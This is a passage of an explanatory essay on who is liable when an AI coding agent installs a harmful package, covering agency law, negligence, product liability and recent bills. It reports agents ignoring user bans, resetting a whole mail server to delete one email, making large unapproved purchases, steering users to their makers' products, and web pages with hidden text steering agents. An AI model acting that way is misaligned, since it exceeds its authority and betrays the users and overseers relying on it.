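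*YUL* objects that cooldowns keep projects on versions with known flaws for longer, and cites a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. That figure doesn't prove that old versions cause the issues, since teams that neglect updates may neglect security in general. But once a flaw is public, each day of waiting gives attackers another day to exploit it.

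The two rules protect against different dangers, so a check could combine them by choosing the newest version that has been public for at least a week, unless that version has a known vulnerability that a later release fixes. This exception should depend on a vulnerability database rather than the publisher's release notes, because an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can call any release an urgent security fix. Even then, the release with the fix could be compromised. Waiting also helps only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. Security companies do some of this, but a week's delay only postpones the harm if they miss the malicious code.

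How long to wait depends on what the firm has to lose. A shop that stores customers' addresses on a public website might fear known flaws more, while a developer whose laptop stores credentials for many systems might fear a poisoned release more. Neither YUL nor the agent can judge that risk for them. The harness maker can set a default, the deployer can change it, and either can later explain the choice.

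## Authority: what the agent was permitted to adopt and to agree to

The harness's settings determine what an agent can do on the firm's laptop, but the owner may not want it to do everything the settings allow. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with the same gap. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who pointed out that people can use a delegated power for more purposes than they should. Lawyers call the permitted uses the person's authority. If the agent had authority to install the PDF package, the owner in effect agreed to the installation, even though she had never heard of the package.

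### Actual and apparent authority

The standard reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts don't have to follow it, but they often do. It describes two main kinds of authority.

People who act for a principal have actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. This authority also covers "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If a business owner asks her bookkeeper to mail the invoices, he may buy stamps without asking.

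Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for the principal. Suppose the firm has an account at a stationer's, and the owner has privately told the bookkeeper to spend no more than $100 there. If he orders $300 of paper, the firm has to pay, because the stationer knew about the account but not the limit. The owner can try to recover the loss from the bookkeeper because he disobeyed her.

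Strictly speaking, these rules don't apply to software. The Restatement requires a legal agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity, and its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt also notes it is hard to say what an AI agent "believes". A court could still borrow the test by asking what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood the owner to want.

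### Four versions of the invoice request

If the owner saw the install command and approved it, she authorised that package and the other packages it needs to work. But she knew only the package's name. Under the Restatement, a legal agent must tell the principal facts that she would want to know, and the request for approval omitted the important fact that the model had looked nothing up. Her approval makes it hard to claim that she never agreed to the package, but it is weak evidence that she accepted the risk.

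An owner who switches approvals off lets the agent act without asking, but only within the task. The agent may install a PDF package the task needs but not a program that mines cryptocurrency, just as an employee given a company card with no spending limit is not authorised to buy a holiday with it. An owner who never opened the settings has expressed no wish about approvals, because the harness maker chose the default for her. Her continued use of the product is weak evidence of what she would have chosen.

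If she had written "do not add new packages", the agent would have no actual authority to install one, however useful it was. It might install one anyway. Cheong, Hua and colleagues cite several studies in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* in which leading models missed users' instructions, more often when there were many instructions or the conversation was long.

The scope of such a ban is also unclear. Read literally, it would let the agent connect to a remote tool server that makes PDFs. Under the Restatement, legal agents must reasonably infer what the principal wants. If the owner's aim was to keep strangers' code away from her customers' data, sending the data to a stranger's computer would defeat that aim. An agent that can't tell why she made the rule should ask her.

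The hardest case is the original one, in which she said nothing about packages. The agent could usually write the code itself, but using a package is the ordinary way to do the job. A freelance programmer would install a well-known PDF package without phoning the client, who would probably find the call annoying, and an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work. However, a competent programmer knows how much of the laptop a package can access and the owner may not, so her silence doesn't show that she accepts the risk.

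Permission to do a task includes permission to adopt what a careful programmer would use without asking. This would normally include a free, widely used package under an ordinary licence, but not a service that costs money or receives the customer list. An agent that has looked nothing up cannot know whether its package fits this description, and so cannot know whether it was permitted to adopt the package.

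### Licences, accounts and purchases

Even free packages come with licences, some with conditions that matter to a business. The GNU Affero General Public License, for example, can require a website that builds on a package to offer its own source code to visitors. The website's owner would gain little by arguing that the agent had no authority to accept such terms, because copyright law generally forbids copying the package without permission, and the licence is her only permission. She would have to meet the conditions, stop using the package or negotiate another licence.

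Authority matters more when the agent spends money, for example by deciding that the firm needs an online PDF service, clicking "I agree" and paying with the firm's saved card.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. Under the Act, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person's review. An electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent. Two agents can do so even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. A firm that uses an electronic agent therefore can't escape a contract just because nobody at the firm read it.

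UETA's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, not a legal agent, and states that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. On this view, the firm itself made the purchase. The commentary also acknowledges that programs might one day act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition if they do. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract that an electronic agent helped to form remains valid if the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind, but the Act doesn't specify when the law does so.

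In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. It also recognises contracts that no person reviewed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, which here means the firm.

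### When the agent errs or exceeds its instructions

An unwelcome purchase may still be authorised. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs much more than she expected. If the agent interpreted "good" reasonably, it acted within its authority, and she should have named a price.

A plain mistake by the agent is different. Suppose the firm sends about 50 invoices a month, for which a $15 monthly plan would be enough, but the agent buys a year's plan for a million documents at $9,000. UETA's rule on errors protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program. If the firm's owner typed 1,000 instead of 100 at an automated checkout that gave her no chance to correct the number, she could cancel, provided she reported the error promptly, returned what she had received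 and had not benefited from it. In the $9,000 purchase, her own program made the mistake, so the ordinary law of mistake applies. That law releases a buyer from a one-sided mistake only in narrow circumstances, for instance when the seller had reason to know of it. A seller whose checkout handles such orders every day may have had no reason to notice.

Under the Model Law, the seller may not rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The owner could probably prove the first condition but not the second. Her case would be much stronger if the seller's page had contained hidden text telling AI agents to choose the largest plan.

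Suppose she had told the agent to spend no more than $50. If the agent is a tool, she is responsible for whatever it does, so her instruction makes no difference to the seller. If a court borrowed the rules of agency law instead, the agent would have lacked actual authority and the seller would have to show apparent authority. The seller could point out that the agent was logged in to the firm's account and had the firm's card. The seller can't see a limit that appears only in the agent's instructions, just as the stationer couldn't see the bookkeeper's. The owner would be better off setting the limit on the card, where it would stop the payment.

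Treating the agent as a tool can therefore be harsher on the owner than treating it as a legal agent, because a principal can disown an act that had neither kind of authority. But agency law also relies on the agent being able to pay compensation, which an AI agent can't do. A person who exceeds their authority generally owes compensation to the principal or, if the principal isn't bound, to the seller.

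Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the customer could be the principal and the company that provides the purchasing agent could be her legal agent, with a legal agent's liability. Even if the company exceeded its authority, a court might find that the customer had ratified the purchase by approving it afterwards. An owner who finds the $9,000 charge and keeps using the service has probably ratified it. Merely pressing the invoice button is not enough, because ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts.

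Businesses have had little success in avoiding responsibility for what their programs do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for careless misinformation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the ruling was not based on breach of contract, it offers little guidance on purchases, but it does suggest that a firm can't shift the blame to its software.

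### The case against AI systems as legal agents

Loyalty is the issue for which it matters most whether agency law applies to AI agents or only offers analogies. The law requires agents to put their principal's interests first, a duty that tools don't have. Coding agents tend to favour their makers' own products. For example, the firm's agent might sign the firm up for a PDF service sold by the agent's maker when a free package would have done the job.

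Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents cannot be legal agents. Their argument has four premises:

1. A legal agent serves an identifiable principal, who has a right to control it. An AI agent has several masters. The companies that trained the model, run it, built the harness and supply the tools all shape what it does, and the user can't see or change most of their influence.
2. A legal agent must be loyal, keep the principal informed, take care and follow lawful instructions. AI agents can't reliably do any of these.
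3. Human agents keep to their duties partly because they could lose money, reputation or freedom. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so liability can't deter it.
4. The law can't simply treat the provider as the agent's employer. Employers answer for what employees do within the scope of their work, and courts decide that scope by asking, for example, whether the employee was pursuing a personal purpose. Such tests don't fit software.

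The first premise seems too strong. An estate agent's employer also trains and directs her, largely out of the client's sight, yet she is still the client's legal agent. Cheong and colleagues accept that such chains can be handled in law by treating each link as a separate pair of principal and agent. The two cases differ mainly because a client can hold the estate agency to known duties, while the user of an AI agent has no equally clear claim against the companies behind it.

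There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. Cheong and colleagues cite an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. They also cite research in which the amount of text a model processed for the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs, so the agent couldn't have told its user in advance what the task would cost. But a careless or disloyal person is still a legal agent who has broken a duty, so poor performance shows only that AI agents would often break the duties, not that they couldn't have them. Cheong and colleagues answer that the duties presuppose an agent with its own judgement, whereas an AI agent is cautious only if somebody has built the caution in. Many people would say the same of a well-trained employee. AI agents may also improve, and the words "not ready" in the paper's title allow for that.

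Better models would not weaken the third premise, because a more reliable agent still has no money or reputation of its own. Kolt makes the related point that agency law mostly deals with human agents who could do the job properly but are tempted not to, while AI agents often fail because they can't do it. Threatening them would therefore not fix the problem. But this shows only that liability has to fall on people and companies, who can be deterred.

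If the argument succeeds, the agent that signed the firm up for its maker's PDF service was not disloyal, because it owed the firm no loyalty. Yet Cheong and colleagues say a provider that favours its commercial partners over the user's best options commits a straightforward breach of loyalty. That can be right only if the provider owes a duty of loyalty, but they also say that no single company in the chain fits the role of legal agent. They suggest new rules that would divide duties among the companies and make claims easier to prove when a company holds the evidence. Until such rules exist, the owner would have to rely on her contract or consumer protection law.

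### Agency law as a guide to design

Kolt is more hopeful, although he agrees that the usual ways of disciplining human agents work poorly on software. He uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when someone delegates a task, and to suggest how to design and regulate AI agents. One lesson is that an overarching duty of loyalty would fill the gaps in an owner's instructions, since she can't list every way an agent might act against her interests.

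He discusses two rules relevant to the PDF service. Agents would have to tell users about facts that could create a conflict of interest, and they could be presumed disloyal until they justified their choice. The agent would then have to disclose that its maker sells the service and explain why the firm is better off paying for it. Bias in a single choice is very hard to prove, so the presumption would help the owner a great deal. It could also burden makers whose product is the best.

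Desai and Riedl treat the law of human agents as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly to software. They then look for technical ways to meet those goals, some of which already exist. For example, agents usually buy through an interface that the seller controls, and the seller can design it to refuse certain orders or ask for confirmation. But Desai and Riedl find that work on training models to act as people want has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. They also propose that an agent should explain its plan before acting, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

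Such a plan would let the owner see that the agent was about to open a paid account, and object. The plan would be useful whatever the agent's real reasons, as long as it named the service and the price. Training for loyalty is less dependable here, because the company that would do the training profits from the bias.

### Shadow principals

The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are a kind of principal that agency law doesn't recognise. She sees their influence over an agent as extensive and lasting but also hidden and incomplete, according to the University of San Diego's *LRC AI Speaker Series* (2026). Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

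The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer uses standing instructions and built-in tools to make it favour shops that share their revenue. The user never sees these instructions or tools and believes that she alone gives the agent orders.

Existing law gives courts no clear basis for holding developers to a principal's or an agent's duties. Lee would still have courts use agency law, but would rework its duties, including loyalty, to take account of shadow principals. This approach fits the case of the PDF service better than the others do because it focuses on the company that gained from the choice, not on the software, which gains nothing when a customer signs up.

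An agent may favor its maker's service because of a hidden instruction, which is plain self-dealing, or because its training unintentionally produced that bias. The traditional duty of loyalty doesn't depend on bad intent, and legal agents who secretly profit from a transaction generally have to hand over the profit even if the principal lost nothing. It would be harsh to apply this rule to a maker that had no idea of the bias, but a maker can't claim ignorance once researchers have measured the bias and published their findings.

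Legal agents can usually cure a conflict of interest by disclosing it and obtaining the principal's consent. A harness could do the same by marking the service as the maker's own product before the agent signs up, but this works only if a person reads the notice. The legal scholar Christoph Busch warns, according to The Regulatory Review, that disclosure rules in European consumer law assume a human reader and so fail when an agent does the buying. If the owner has switched approvals off, the maker would need to do more, such as having the agent stop and ask before choosing any of the maker's paid services.

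### Bills in Congress

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which would write duties of this kind into US law. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. A June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), would forbid an agent to benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user foreseeable harm or act against the user's reasonable expectations. The agent would have to use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records of what it does, and get the user's express permission before passing its authority on to another company's AI system. Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service.

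The wording leaves a gap for shadow principals because it prohibits benefits to the agent, which is software, but does not mention benefits to the company that provides it. The owner would have to argue that steering her to the maker's PDF service went against her reasonable expectations. The draft also covers only agents that users authorise to deal with consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so a coding agent that installs a package from npm would probably fall outside it. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when it acts without authorisation.

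A second bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley described his plan as liability for reckless design and reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). This bill has not become law either. It targets agents that break into other people's systems, and would do little for an owner whose agent installed a thief's package on her own.

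## Care: the duty to choose helpers well

Even if the agent had permission to install a package, its owner may have been careless to let it choose one. If the PDF package copies the customer list, the customers can ask whether anyone should have prevented it. People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in their position, and they are liable if their negligence harms someone they had a duty to protect.

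People delegated work long before software existed, and the law has rules about how well they must choose their helpers. Some rules hold the person who delegates responsible for whatever the helper does, while others hold her responsible only for her own carelessness.

### A helper's helper

Suppose an outside bookkeeper handles a firm's accounts as its legal agent and passes the invoicing to a colleague. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the colleague is a subagent, and the bookkeeper is responsible to the firm for her conduct, even if she had excellent references. He also needs the firm's authority to appoint her.

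This rule would suit the firm's owner, because somebody else would answer to her for the AI agent's choices. But a program cannot be a legal agent, "even when serving an intermediary function", as Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook, so it can neither be a subagent nor appoint one. A package's publisher is a person, but never agreed to act on the firm's behalf and under its control, as a legal agent must. The comparison with subagents fits best when the firm's AI agent hands a task to another company's AI agent, since that company at least offers to work for others. Even then, the owner would have to show that the company providing her own AI agent was her legal agent, which is doubtful under current law.

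The rule would not help the customers either, because it covers only what the bookkeeper owes the firm. In California, someone who lawfully appoints a subagent is not responsible to outsiders for what the subagent does (*Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*).

### Fault in choosing

Swiss law is more lenient towards people who had permission to delegate. Under article 399 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911), someone who passes a client's business to a third party without authority is liable for the third party's actions "as if they were his own". If he had authority, he is liable only if he failed to take due care in selecting and instructing the third party. Lawyers call such carelessness fault in choosing, or *culpa in eligendo*. The authority can come from the client's consent, necessity or custom.

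Suppose a freelance programmer uses a coding agent to build the firm's website. If the owner had forbidden outside packages and the agent installed one anyway, a court applying the Swiss rule by analogy would hold the programmer liable for any harm the package caused, however carefully he had chosen the agent. If she had allowed packages, he would be liable only for choosing or instructing the agent poorly, for example by not telling it to check versions for known flaws.

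The analogy is weaker for packages than for some other components. Installing a package is more like buying nails than hiring a bricklayer. A tool server that receives the invoice data and sends back a PDF is closer to hired help, because another company's computer does the work.

Section 664 of the German Civil Code contains a similar rule for people who act for others without pay, but it distinguishes handing a task over from using an assistant. Someone who hands a task over with permission is liable only for fault in handing it over, while someone who uses an assistant is also liable for the assistant's faults. A programmer who works with a coding agent keeps the task, so the stricter rule for assistants seems the better comparison.

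Section 831 of the same code protects outsiders. Someone who assigns a task to another person is liable if that person unlawfully harms an outsider while doing it. She can avoid liability by proving either that she took due care in choosing the helper and, where relevant, in providing equipment and managing the work, or that the harm would have happened anyway. The injured person doesn't have to show that the helper was badly chosen. The section covers only human helpers, but if a court or legislature extended it to AI agents, a firm whose agent caused harm would have to explain why it trusted that agent, and would probably need a better reason than that the agent came with the laptop.

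### The sugar beet case

American law usually leaves the burden of proof with the injured person, as in *Alonzo v. Menholt*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in July 2024. During the 2018 sugar beet harvest, a truck driver named Alberto Lopez crossed the centre line of a highway and seriously injured Pedro Alonzo. Lopez had a suspended licence and several convictions for drink-driving. His employer, Braaten Farms, had not interviewed him or checked his driving record. Menholt Farms had hired Braaten Farms to haul its beets and had never asked how it chose its drivers. Alonzo sued Menholt Farms for choosing its contractor carelessly.

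The court held that Minnesota, like most US states, allows such a claim. It drew on section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of the law on civil wrongs. That section requires people who hire a contractor to take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful one if the work could physically injure others when done badly, or if the contractor is to perform a duty that the hirer owes to others. A hirer who doesn't take that care is liable for the physical harm that results. This liability is for the hirer's own carelessness, so it is consistent with the general rule that people are not liable for their contractors' mistakes.

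How carefully the hirer must choose depends on how dangerous the work is and how much skill it requires. For simple work with little risk, she may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. For highly dangerous work that requires special skill, she may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate the contractor. The court expected this heavier duty to fall mostly on businesses that understand the work. By this standard, the owner of the small firm could probably rely on a well-known coding agent's reputation, unless she knew of a weakness. A software company that lets agents work on its clients' systems would have to find out how those agents choose components.

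The case closely resembles the invoice example: Menholt Farms corresponds to the owner, Braaten Farms to the agent and Lopez to the package. Nobody had vetted Lopez, and Menholt said he would not have wanted Lopez as a driver if he had known Lopez's record. The trial court ruled for Menholt Farms because "the circle of liability must close at the hiring of the independent contractor". It asked why anyone would otherwise use a contractor. An appeal judge disagreed, reasoning that a jury could find that Braaten Farms was careless in hiring drivers and that Menholt Farms should have known this. In her view, a contractor can be the wrong one to hire because it chooses helpers badly. The Supreme Court divided evenly on whether the case should have gone to a jury, so the ruling for Menholt Farms stood.

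The appeal judge's view is more persuasive for AI agents. Alonzo sued Braaten and Lopez as well as Menholt Farms, but nobody can sue an AI agent for choosing badly. Finding out how an agent chooses is also easier. Menholt would have had to question a man he had known for most of his life, whereas researchers can test the same agent hundreds of times and publish the results.

Section 411 applies only if the harm results from the same quality that made the choice careless. If the owner picked an agent known to accept vulnerable versions, but the customer list leaked because a thief had hijacked a sound package, her carelessness about versions would not make her liable. The section also covers only physical harm. It could apply if a bad package made a warehouse robot hit someone, but a leaked list of addresses is not a physical injury. UNC School of Government's *Employment Relationship* (2023),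 a model jury instruction for North Carolina, refers to protecting others from "injury" or "damage", though "damage" may mean only damage to property. The customers would probably have to rely on general negligence law or data protection law, and use the rules on choosing contractors as a guide to what reasonable care involves.

### Is the deployer at fault?

These rules suggest a simple argument against whoever puts an agent to work:

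1. Whoever delegates a choice must ensure that the delegate makes it with reasonable care.
2. An agent that adopts a component without vetting it does not choose with reasonable care.
3. A deployer who delegates the choice to such an agent is therefore at fault.

The claim about delegation is stronger than the rules on choosing contractors support. A hirer must take reasonable care in choosing a contractor, but she does not guarantee that the contractor will always be careful. If the deployer's duty is only to take reasonable care, the conclusion doesn't follow from the agent's behavior alone. It also requires that the deployer knew, or should have known, that the agent might not vet what it installs, and that she could have done something about it with reasonable effort or expense.

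The claim about vetting is also too broad. Careful programmers install famous packages without investigating them, but they would not install an obscure one just because its name sounded right. An agent may treat both the same way.

It is also unclear how a machine could choose carelessly, since carelessness means neglecting a duty and an agent has none. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, avoid this problem by focusing on the people involved. A person who picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking other agents, they think negligent supervision, a failure to monitor or control the agent properly, fits better. Both kinds of negligence concern human care. The agent's failure to vet a package is then evidence of what people should have guarded against, much as a machine's history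 of jamming is evidence against a factory that kept running it.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known case that also put the fault on people. Lawyers had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT made up. In 2023 a federal court in New York found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting the decisions and then defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Invented court decisions are much like invented packages, since both sound plausible and a quick search would expose them. But lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and these lawyers had the citations in front of them. The owner of the small firm isn't trained to check packages and may never have seen this one's name.

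Gabison and Xian add that supervision should increase with the risk. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. But the owner can hardly supervise an installation that takes a few seconds, so she mostly has to supervise by setting limits and checks in advance.

### What a precaution may cost

A common test for whether someone should have taken a precaution comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. It is negligent to omit the precaution if:

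B < P × L

Few precautions prevent every accident, so it is more accurate to count only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If it lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, the test becomes:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

The numbers in this example are invented. The firm's agent adopts 20 components a year. One component in 20,000 leaks the customer list, and each leak costs the customers $60,000 in total. The expected loss is therefore 20 × $60,000 / 20,000, or $60 a year. An automatic check before installation would catch 70 percent of the bad components, preventing $42 of that loss. Computing and false alarms would cost $1.70 a year, and the owner's time is worth $60 an hour.

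| Precaution | Cost per firm per year | Expected loss prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner finds a check, adapts it to npm and installs it, which takes two hours | $121.70 | $42 | No |
| The harness maker builds the check in, at $500,000 a year for a million similar firms | $2.20 | $42 | Yes |
| The owner turns on a check that the harness already includes, which takes a minute | $2.70 | $42 | Yes |
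| A programmer also reads every component, at $400 each, which raises the share caught to 95 percent | $8,000 | $15 | No |

With these numbers, the harness maker would be negligent for leaving out the check, but the owner would not be negligent for failing to set it up herself. Once the harness includes the check, an owner who knows about it and leaves it turned off is negligent.

This result agrees with an idea from law and economics, discussed by Gabison and Xian, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. They point out that users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent, or to change the agent if they do detect one. Providers may object that they can't anticipate how customers will use their agents. Gabison and Xian suggest that the two sides could divide the risk by contract once the law is clear. However, a contract between the harness maker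 and the firm would not remove the customers' own claims.

Whether a programmer should read each component can depend on the amount at stake. If the same bad component could do $50 million of damage in a hospital's network, reading each component would cost $400 and prevent an expected loss of $625. The hospital should therefore pay for the reading, although the small firm need not.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they can change with what deployers do. An attacker can gain more by publishing bad components when more agents install them without checking. A firm that considers only its own losses will also check too little, because much of the harm falls on its customers. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but the commentary to section 411 expresses the same idea without numbers by making the required care proportionate to the danger.

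### Foreseeing a kind of mistake

People are generally negligent only if they could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Yao argues that this test is hard to apply to AI agents, because neither the user nor the developer can predict an agent's particular error. Other scholars reply that foreseeing errors of that general kind is enough. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the blame among several parties.

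Ordinary cases support the general approach. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked can be liable without foreseeing who will slip. Agents' mistakes are also more regular than most accidents, because different models invent some of the same package names and choose some of the same risky versions.

Any failure is foreseeable, however, if it is described generally enough. Everyone knows that software sometimes fails, but a deployer can't act on that. A useful description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. A deployer who knows that agents sometimes name packages that do not exist can look the names up, and one who knows that agents accept versions with known flaws can consult a vulnerability database.

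What someone should have foreseen also depends on their position. Companies that make harnesses can be expected to follow research on their products, and researchers have told some of them directly about invented names. A shop owner can't be expected to read security papers, though a clear warning in the harness would make it much harder for her to claim she didn't know.

A defendant might also blame the thief who published the malicious package. Someone else's crime can free a careless person from liability, but usually not when the precaution they failed to take was meant to prevent that crime. For example, a guard who forgets to lock a shop can share liability with the burglar.

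### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Its definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is broad enough to include any coding agent.

If the customers sued in California, neither the firm nor the harness maker could defend itself by saying that the agent picked the package on its own. But the law doesn't automatically make either of them liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The customers would still have to prove that lack of care, and defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability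 and other people's fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified how the bill affects other defences and evidence, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The distinction may be hard to maintain in court. A firm is not allowed to argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a good lawyer will recast the first argument as the second. Published measurements of how often agents make a particular mistake may help the customers more than AB 316 does, because they make it harder to call the mistake unforeseeable.

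### When agents choose other agents

AB 316 is harder to apply when several companies' agents work together. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, gives the example of one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. She points out that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The first company might argue, for example, that it neither developed nor used the agent that did the damage.

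Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handover, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity traceable to its developer. She also proposes that legislators decide how to divide liability. One of her options is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless that developer proves otherwise.

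That presumption would give the injured person an obvious company to sue. But Gabison and Xian warn that if only the coordinating agent carries liability, nobody has a reason to improve the agents it calls. If a court cannot separate the causes, they expect it to hold each party liable for the full loss, so that the injured person can recover it from any of them. A small firm that was partly at fault could then have to pay for other companies' mistakes, though it might recover some of the money from them. They therefore recommend that the companies agree in advance on how to divide the cost.

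In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) derives a simpler rule for tracing responsibility from Promise Theory, his account of how independent parts of a system cooperate. In this theory, nobody can make a promise on another's behalf, so whoever receives a service is responsible for deciding whether to accept it. An agent is therefore responsible for the tools it activates and must reject their results if they are false. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it.

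Burgess uses "agent" to mean the harness, so he is not blaming the model. The harness controls whether the model's suggestion is carried out, however bad it is. On that reading, his rule puts responsibility where a check before installation would be easiest. The rule's weakness is that someone can be free to refuse a component yet unable to tell that it is bad. Accepting a well-disguised fake is a choice, but not necessarily a careless one. Burgess allows that negligent policies could shift the balance of blame.

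Yao's proposal, also from June 2026, assigns liability according to how each harmful step relates to what the user asked for. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the user is like someone who hires an independent contractor, and is not normally liable for the agent's methods. Liability should then fall on the developer or deployer who gave the agent too much freedom. Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal for another to an employee who leaves work to run a private errand. In that case, the developer is liable even if it was not careless.

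An unvetted package is hard to classify, but one installed to make PDFs surely counts as a choice of means. A step counts as a choice of means if it connects to the user's goal in the ordinary way, even if she never authorised it. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classes even this as a means to his goal. However, Yao also lists "unvetted tool calls" made without the user's confirmation as a form of drift, which suggests a comparison with the employee on an errand.

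Treating the agent as a contractor does not fully release the user from liability, because people must choose their contractors with care. In a small firm, the user is also the deployer, so a rule that moves liability from the user to "the developer or deployer" may leave it with the same person.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that AI requires a new system of liability. He argues that AI is mostly like other products, and that the law has dealt with similar problems before, such as uncertainty in medical malpractice cases about whether better treatment would have helped the patient. He favours limited changes for systems that are especially complex, or whose benefits go largely to people other than those who pay for them. He also distinguishes people who choose to use AI from people merely exposed to it, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved.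 The owner chose to use an agent, but her customers, like the patient, could not have taken precautions.

Yao's most practical suggestion is a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would fit within existing negligence law. It would require developers to build agents that ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain they are and where their information comes from, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A user who knowingly switched to a more autonomous mode after a specific warning might bear more of the blame.

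An agent that asked the user only when a package failed a check would probably meet the standard better than one that asked about every package, because users asked that often would soon approve everything. The requirement to keep records may help the owner most. If the harness maker had kept no records, Yao would let a court assume that they would have counted against the maker. Without that assumption, the owner might be unable to prove that the agent never looked the package up.

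## Defect: when a bad choice makes the agent a faulty product

A customer who sues for negligence has to show that someone was careless. Under product liability law, the customer generally has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. So if an agent that installs a harmful package is a defective product, its maker may have to pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

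The most important new law on defective products is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces one from 1985. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old law, though an update that substantially changes an agent may bring it under the new one.

### Software as a product

The Directive lists software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanations printed before the articles, this applies whether the software runs on the user's laptop or on someone else's computer, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells another company's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. A coding agent is therefore a product, and so is a package that a business supplies.

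Skills are harder to classify. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and "mere source code". A skill that consists only of written instructions looks like information, but an agent may follow it much as a computer runs a program. If a court treated such a skill as information, its publisher would not face product liability even if the instructions led an agent to delete somebody's files.

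### Which losses count

The leak of the customer list mostly falls outside the Directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for professional purposes.

The EU's Product Liability Directive distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data, and an invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself for a claim under it. Customers whose addresses a thief has copied would have to rely on data protection law or negligence. The firm can't claim under the Directive at all, because it is a company.

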